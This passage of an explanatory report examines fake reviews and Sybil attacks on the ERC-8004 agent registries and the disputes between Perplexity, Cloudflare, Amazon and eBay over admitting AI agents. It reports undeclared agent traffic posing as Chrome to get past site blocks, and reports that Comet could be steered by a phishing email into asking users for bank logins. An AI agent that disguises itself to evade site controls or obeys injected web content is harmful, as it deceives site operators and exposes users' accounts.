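Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BSC and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Even a listed service may not work. One stock description of a trading agent appeared 49,187 times, almost always on BSC.

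*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, covers the main network until 9 June. It classifies 32,865 of 34,019 agents, or about 97 per cent, as inactive. Bulk registration explains only part of this, since 94 per cent of individually registered agents were also inactive. Some of the inactive agents may do business that never appears on the blockchain, which OB-David thinks is quite likely because Ethereum's transaction fees are high.

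### Who writes the reviews

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing how their blockchain addresses were funded. A new address cannot pay a transaction fee until someone sends it currency, so the researchers identified the address that first funded each reviewer, then the address that first funded that one, and so on back to the original source. If several reviewers shared a source, on one network or across several, the researchers flagged them as probably belonging to one campaign. They then removed all the flagged reviewers' reviews to see what was left.

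| Network | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Reviews from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no valid review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

This test can flag innocent people, because unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from the exchange's address. Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) but do not mention leaving out exchanges. The test can also miss a campaign whose organiser funds each address from a different source.

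The behaviour of some flagged groups is much harder to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the network's total. These reviews covered just 312 agents, and 73 per cent of the reviews gave the value 70. On Base, 80 addresses each gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the addresses then became inactive. A smart contract had funded this group, so the main test would have missed it. The exact percentages could therefore be too high or too low, but there is good evidence that automated campaigns wrote most of the reviews on BSC. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum, where unflagged reviewers wrote more than half of the reviews.

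### Why one person can pass for a crowd

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities that appear independent. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is hard to prevent without a central authority that vouches for participants' identities.

One possible defence is to make each identity prove that it has resources of its own, for example by solving a computing puzzle. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants. This limit holds only if all identities have to solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on a single computer and create any number of identities.

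Another defence is to let existing participants vouch for new ones. But if a newcomer needs three participants to vouch for it, an attacker that gets three fake identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

ERC-8004 has neither defence. A reviewer can use a new address for every review, and an owner can use one to get round the ban on self-review. Each review typically costs 5.5 cents in fees on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BSC and Base. Douceur's result therefore predicts that anyone can pose as many reviewers. How many people do this will depend on what they stand to gain.

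The draft on Ethereum's website acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and said that others were expected to build systems that rate the reviewers. Such systems are a form of vouching, so they will have the problem Douceur described unless they limit how much trust each reviewer can pass on.

### False praise and false accusations

Fake reviews can make a bad agent look good or get an honest one excluded. Which is easier depends on how strict buyers are.

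Suppose reviews are scored from 0 to 100, and buyers refuse any seller whose average is below 90. If an honest ticket seller has 20 genuine reviews averaging 95, two fake zeros lower its average to about 86. Posting those two reviews on Base costs about half a cent. A dishonest seller with 20 genuine reviews averaging 20 needs 140 fake perfect reviews to reach 90, which cost about 38 cents. If buyers instead accept any average of at least 50, it takes 19 fake zeros to exclude the honest seller and 12 fake perfect reviews to get the dishonest one accepted. A higher threshold therefore keeps dishonest sellers out more effectively, but it also makes honest sellers very easy to exclude.

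Using the median instead of the average removes most of this difference. An attacker then needs about 20 fake reviews in either case, though on Base these still cost less than 6 cents.

Most agents have far fewer than 20 reviews. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, on each network, one more perfect review would be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. On Ethereum, they found signs that fake praise went to agents that might attract customers. Among agents with a valid description, a service and at least one review not flagged as suspicious, removing the flagged reviews lowered the typical score by 16 points.

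On BSC, removing the flagged reviews had the opposite effect and raised the typical score by 9 points. This is weak evidence of smearing, because a campaign that gives nearly every agent a 70 will lower the average of any agent whose other reviews are better, even if nobody means to harm it.

The study does not establish how many bad reviews were lies, or whether any buyer refused an agent because of its score. Few agents did much business in the first half of 2026, so there was little to gain from smearing one. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median total income was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. These figures leave out payments to shared accounts or through intermediaries, so true incomes may be higher. The data are therefore good evidence that an open record fills up with junk when reviews are cheap to post, but much weaker evidence about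 a busy market. More trade would bring more honest reviews but also make fake ones more profitable.

### Reviews that require a payment

At least 98.7 per cent of the reviews on each network cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment used by x402, a payment system for software. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept only reviews that cite a payment or task others can verify.

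*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one source of such evidence. A buyer deposits the price of a job, and an evaluator decides whether the seller has completed it. That decision could then become part of the seller's reputation. The evaluator's honesty is essential because nobody else can mark the job as complete.

Requiring reviewers to pay the agent they review works much better against smears than against false praise. An attacker would have to pay a seller of $50 tickets $100 to post two zeros about it, although the attacker might recover some of the money by reselling the tickets. An operator that reviews its own agent gets its payment back, less any fees. If a marketplace charges 5 per cent, $1,000 of fake sales costs the operator $50. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reviews backed by larger payments, but the operator would still lose only the fee.

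The little evidence available is hard to interpret. On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and the funding test flagged 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as among reviews that cited no payment. Many of these payments were real, since 668 went through one marketplace's shared account. Operators may have been paying their own agents, or the marketplace may have funded its customers' addresses, causing the test to mistake ordinary customers for a campaign.

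### Limiting what a fake reputation can steal

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money buyers can lose to agents with fake reputations. It does not identify which reviews are fake.

AgentValve gives trust between agents a monetary limit, called its capacity. If agent A trusts B with $10 and B trusts C with $10, then A may pay C up to $10 even though A knows nothing about C. Suppose honest agents trust a cheat and its fake identities with $20 in total. The fakes can claim to trust one another with thousands of dollars, but every payment from an honest buyer has to use some of that $20, so the honest agents cannot lose more than $20 between them unless they extend more trust.

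A payment reserves capacity along its route until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report releases the capacity for future payments, while a bad one removes it permanently. A cheat therefore loses access to buyers as its victims complain, without anyone having to ban it. But a patient cheat can first earn more trust through honest sales, which raises its limit, and then steal up to that limit.

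An attacker could also pose as a buyer, route payments through honest agents and file false complaints to destroy those agents' capacity. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker can destroy no more capacity than (H − 1) times the total it has paid to honest agents, where H is the largest number of links allowed in a route. If H is 4, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $300 of capacity. That makes false accusations far more expensive than under ERC-8004, though the attacker can still destroy more capacity than it has paid for.

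In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the predicted limit, which mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the first trusted agents, from which all other trust derives, are honest. Somebody has to choose them, so the system still has a small version of the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. Newcomers that want to sell can get their first connection by paying a fee to one of these agents. Approving a payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is a lot for agents that may earn less than a dollar in total.

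### Shared threat lists

A shared threat list would spread both accurate and false warnings about agents quickly. *ERC-8259*, a 2026 draft by a developer who posts as ibonon, combines a reputation score from 0 to 1,000 with threat reports rated from 0 (benign) to 4 (confirmed malicious). Programs that follow its suggested rule would let an agent act freely if its score is above 700 and its threat level is no higher than 1. They would reject an agent whose score is below 300 or whose threat level is 3 or more.

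Level 3 means an attempted attack and requires no confirmation. If the list accepted one false report, a ticket seller with a score of 990 could therefore lose access to every service that follows the rule. The draft identifies false reporting as a danger but does not specify who may change a reputation score. Its interface has a function for submitting a threat report but none for contesting or withdrawing one.

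One remedy under discussion is to require several signatures for important changes. This helps only if the signatures come from different people, which an open registry cannot easily establish. Another remedy is to make reporters risk a stake. Suppose a competitor would take over a tenth of the excluded seller's business, and that this share is worth 1 per period, or 19 in total, as in the running example. If a false report has an even chance of exposure before it does any harm, the stake must be at least 19 to deter the competitor. A real victim would have to risk the same amount to warn others, and would gain nothing by it.

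In a reply to *ERC-8259*, the operator of Agent Health Monitor, a commercial scoring service, pointed out that having little evidence about an agent is different from having evidence against it. Under the draft's rule, an agent with a score of 400 faces the same restrictions whether the score is based on one observation or 200. The service attaches a confidence level to each score, so a buyer could try a newcomer with a small order instead of refusing it. This would help honest newcomers, but if confidence depends on the number of observations, an attacker with enough addresses can fake the confidence level too.

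## How platforms shut agents out, and whom it hits

A service can act on an agent's record only if it recognises the agent when the agent connects. The best-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026 were largely about recognising agents, because website owners wanted AI agents to identify themselves and one company had reasons not to identify its own.

### How a service recognises an agent

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask programs, by name, to keep away from some or all pages. Programs can ignore the file, so an owner who wants to enforce it also needs a firewall rule that rejects the named programs. If an operator publishes the network addresses its agents use, the site owner can check that a request comes from one of them. When a visitor gives no reliable name, the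 owner can compare its traffic with patterns typical of automated programs.

Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an operator signs each request with its private key and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, has accepted these signatures since June 2025 (Cloudflare, *Changelog*, 2026). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the scheme, which is still a draft being developed by an IETF working group. A valid signature proves who holds the key, but the operator can still use that key to sign fraudulent requests.

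Services that require a login can also recognise an agent by its account. After login, the service issues a token, a code that the agent's software sends with each later request. The service can cancel the token at any time.

Platforms generally refuse agents in one of two ways. Some keep a blocklist, but a banned ticket seller that returns under a new name gets in until somebody notices. Others admit only agents on an approved list, which keeps out the returning seller along with every honest newcomer. These platforms can remove a single agent by cancelling its token or key, without changing the rule for others.

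Each identifier covers more than the agent that misbehaved, and the choice of identifier largely determines who else suffers.

| What the service bans | Who else the ban can hit |
|---|---|
| A declared name | Everyone who uses the same software |
| A network address | Other customers of the same hosting company |
| A pattern of traffic | Unrelated programs that behave similarly |
| A signing key | Every agent that signs with that key |
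| An account | The customer, if the agent uses the customer's own login |

Signatures also make it easier to track one operator's activity across sites. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit its volume, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy but would probably make it hard for a website to build a record of any one sender's conduct.

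### Cloudflare removes Perplexity from its list

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, an AI company whose main service answers questions by reading web pages, of evading website blocks (Contrary Research, *Debating the Open Internet*, 2025). *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, presented Cloudflare's evidence. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked the programs it declared as its own. Cloudflare therefore set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and forbade all automated access to them. When it asked Perplexity what the sites contained, Perplexity answered in detail.

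Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests arrived from software that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. They estimate this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots, automated visitors whose identity it vouches for. It also added the undeclared traffic's pattern to a blocking rule that all its customers can use.

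Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for other people's traffic. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that many firms can hire, and that it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Perplexity sent at most 1.5 per cent of that traffic.

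Both companies could be partly right. The test websites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages that their owners had closed to it, but a handful of requests would have been enough for that. The estimate of millions of requests depends on whether Cloudflare could tell one user of a shared service from another. If it couldn't, its new rule may have blocked companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

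Perplexity also objected to being treated as a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk. Montti reports in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* that the company argued its software acts for a user, because it fetches a page only when that user asks a question. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has recognized this distinction by letting its customers set separate rules for search, training and agents. Cloudflare (2026) defines agents as automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf". The separate rules also make it easier for a website to refuse all agents, which is not what Perplexity had asked for.

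Where Cloudflare's block held, Perplexity could not access the test sites and used other websites instead, and its answers about the test sites became vaguer. Users bore the immediate loss because they got worse answers. Cloudflare announced the penalty together with the evidence, so its report cannot show whether Perplexity behaved differently afterwards. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change after they published, but they also expected operators to keep developing new ways to avoid detection.

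The same team ran its test on ChatGPT, which stopped when robots.txt disallowed access and again when it reached a block page. OpenAI also signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. This shows that a large AI company can run such a service without disguising it. It is only weak evidence that the threat of delisting makes companies behave honestly, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to comply.

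### Amazon tries to keep out a shopping agent

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) alleges that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. By Amazon's account, Perplexity responded to its objections by agreeing to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms. In 2025 it came back with Comet, whose assistant shops through the customer's own Amazon account.

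Amazon noticed the assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the assistant. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet designed to get past the block, and that Comet was still posing as Google Chrome in the autumn.

These are one side's allegations. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis of the case, also states that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In a public reply quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" and defended people's freedom to shop with an assistant of their choice.

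If Kaba's description is accurate, pressure from Amazon changed Perplexity's conduct once, for less than a year. The effect may have faded partly because different accounts were involved. In 2024 Amazon could have closed accounts that Perplexity managed. In 2025 the accounts belonged to Amazon's own customers, and closing them would have hurt people Amazon wanted to keep. That left Amazon to block the software, which it first had to recognise. Exclusion also burdened Amazon, which had to investigate the assistant, block it and then start again.

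Cloudflare's delisting does not seem to have made Perplexity more open with Amazon. The letter describes disguised visits that continued for weeks after Cloudflare's announcement. But the two cases involve different products, and Perplexity may have thought that an assistant in a customer's browser had a much stronger right to enter a site than a program collecting pages.

There is no sign in either case that the AI system took the ban into account. People at Perplexity decided whether to identify the software and whether to release a new version, so any deterrent effect had to come from influencing the company's decisions.

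### The courts ask who is using the account

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

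The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken either law.

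The judges kept the decision narrow, stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might have been different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers connected directly to Amazon's. Amazon could still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

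Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to an August report, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stands while the case continues in the district court. The injunction is weak evidence on whether a court-ordered ban works, because Rijo writes that it had kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts, while MediaPost describes it only as an order that would have done so.

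Amazon can still try to block the assistant, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. That points towards sanctions on customers, who can do little in response. A shopper can stop using the assistant, but only Perplexity can make it identify itself. The operator's role was split between the customer, who controlled the account, and Perplexity, which controlled most of the software's behaviour.

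In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that people could accidentally get into serious legal trouble if websites add more contractual barriers. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets. A platform may therefore be able to win a case against an agent's supplier under other legal theories, even when customers deploy the agent.

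### eBay bans agents that have done nothing yet

eBay adopted a general rule instead of pursuing one company. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, reported that the marketplace had rewritten its user agreement with effect from 20 February 2026. As quoted in PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, the agreement forbids buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", unless eBay has given permission. eBay had already put a similar ban in its policy for robots and agents in December 2025, according to Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* adds that eBay's robots.txt file names particular companies, including Perplexity.

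eBay's stated aim, as Mingas reports it, is to protect the experience of human buyers and to stop uncontrolled bots from undermining that experience and the company's revenue. The new terms do not accuse any particular agent of misconduct. They burden everyone who would like to shop with an unapproved agent, the developers of those agents, and perhaps sellers who lose a sale when an agent's user buys somewhere else.

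A rule like this can prevent harm, but it gives an excluded agent no reason to behave well, because the agent has no eBay income to lose and good behavior won't get it admitted. The rule could influence conduct if eBay gave permission to agents with good records and withdrew it after a proven fraud. The limited evidence suggests that permission depends on business agreements. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because eBay was working with OpenAI on a trial of the Operator agent.

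### When honest labelling leads to refusal

Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant made commercial sense, because Amazon had said it would not admit the assistant. Any system that relies on agents to declare themselves has this problem, since declaring can get an agent excluded. Suppose websites admit 30 per cent of agents that declare themselves and fail to notice 60 per cent of those that don't. A declared agent then reaches half as many websites as an undeclared one.

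Websites can change this by admitting more of the agents that identify themselves, or by detecting more of those that don't. Corral and colleagues claim that Cloudflare's system classified all the undeclared Perplexity traffic they observed as automated. The true detection rate could be lower, because they could not count traffic they had failed to notice.

A more recent change at Cloudflare may discourage honest labelling of agents. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that websites joining its network from 15 September 2026 would by default block agents on pages that display ads but still allow search engines. Website owners can change this setting, but many people never change a default. An agent that declares itself would then be blocked from many of these pages, however well it had behaved.

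### Does one platform's ban matter if others do not follow?

An agent loses more from a ban when more of its business goes through whoever imposes it. Suppose the agent in the running example earns its 10 per period in equal amounts from 100 websites, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught if it cheats. If only the website it cheated bans it, it loses 0.1 per period, and the threat of a ban deters frauds worth up to 0.95. If a company that filters traffic for 20 of the websites blocks it from all 20, the threat deters frauds worth up to 19. If all 100 websites refuse it, that figure rises to 95.

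Cloudflare is an intermediary of this kind. A website that uses its blocking rule does not have to investigate Perplexity or even know about the dispute. This solves much of the problem faced by the merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' study, who needed a reason to look up a stranger's record. Larger customers that want to decide for themselves can search BotBase, Cloudflare's directory of the bots and agents it tracks.

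One very large platform can have a similar effect without any coordination. If the agent earns half its income from one store and cannot replace that income elsewhere, a ban from that store alone deters frauds worth up to 47.5. Amazon might be this important to some shopping agents. But Comet's users can take the assistant to other stores, and when they do, Perplexity loses less from Amazon's ban and Amazon loses sales. A platform can therefore punish an agent on its own if most shoppers consider the platform indispensable. A ban by a smaller platform mostly sends the agent's customers to competing platforms.

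Coordination also spreads mistakes. In this example, an honest agent loses 1% of its income if a single website wrongly blocks it, and 20% if the intermediary does.

### Mistaken bans and the lack of an appeal

The BrowserBase dispute shows how hard it can be to settle who was responsible for a pattern of traffic. In their announcement, Corral and colleagues describe their evidence in some detail but mention no procedure for contesting it, and Perplexity made its case through public posts. Cloudflare does publish a list of what it expects, which is that operators identify their bots honestly, use a separate bot for each activity, respect robots.txt and never bypass security measures. The list helps an operator that wants to reform and regain access, but not one that Cloudflare has confused with somebody else.

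Perplexity also complained, Montti reports, that Cloudflare fails to tell helpful assistants from harmful bots and so risks blocking both. Cloudflare's customers can set a challenge instead of a block, as Corral and colleagues mentioned in their original post, which lets visitors continue if they prove they are human. An honest agent shopping for someone may still fail the challenge.

Perplexity got a proper hearing only because Amazon wanted a court order. The judges examined how Perplexity's assistant worked and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They ruled about nine months after Amazon sued. A small developer that a platform blocks without going to court would have to bring a case itself, and few could afford months of legal fees while shut out of the platform.

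The courts may also be the wrong place to seek a remedy. McCarthy points out that the Ninth Circuit worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. The judges were interpreting an anti-hacking law, which does not address whether a platform should give reasons for a block, correct its mistakes or readmit an agent after its developer has fixed a fault.

### Shutting out rivals in the name of safety

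Platforms that refuse agents often compete with the companies that make those agents. Amazon earns money by showing shoppers ads, and The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon called Perplexity's assistant "a textbook violation" of the law.

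Amazon has a reasonable argument about openness. In its public statement, it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. In a letter, Amazon's lawyer also cites published reports that attackers could use Comet to steal data, and that Comet would follow a phishing email to a malicious website and ask its user for bank login details. An agent that can log into shopping accounts is a security risk if a malicious web page can take control of it. But the lawyer also complains that the assistant may not choose the best price or delivery method, which is a matter of quality that customers can judge for themselves. The appeals court found the security concerns unconvincing on the evidence it had, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost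 reports.

Amazon also says that it expects to work with outside agents eventually. In remarks quoted by CX Dive, it complains that for now their prices and delivery estimates are often wrong and that they have no information about a customer's shopping history. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites. EcommerceBytes cites it as an example of the technology that eBay's new terms prohibit, so bans on agents affect Amazon too.

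A platform that loses advertising income to agents needs no persuading to turn them away, which helps enforcement. But it also has a reason to turn away agents that have never cheated anyone and to call this a safety measure. Cloudflare's default at least makes the commercial motive clear, since it applies only to pages with ads. Outsiders could judge a platform's motives more easily if it published its rules for agents' conduct and applied them equally to its own agent and its partners' agents.

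The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Under that reading, a company could have controlled which software people used with their own accounts by threatening a hacking claim.

Some companies are too important for most websites to exclude. Willison (2026) observes that Google, and apparently Microsoft, use the same robots.txt name for building search indexes and for training AI models. To keep its pages out of Google's training data, a website therefore has to give up its place in Google's search results, which very few can do without. Smaller AI companies have no search traffic to offer, so websites lose little by refusing them. Willison considers this unfair to the smaller companies and wonders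 whether Cloudflare has enough influence to make Google separate search indexing from AI training.
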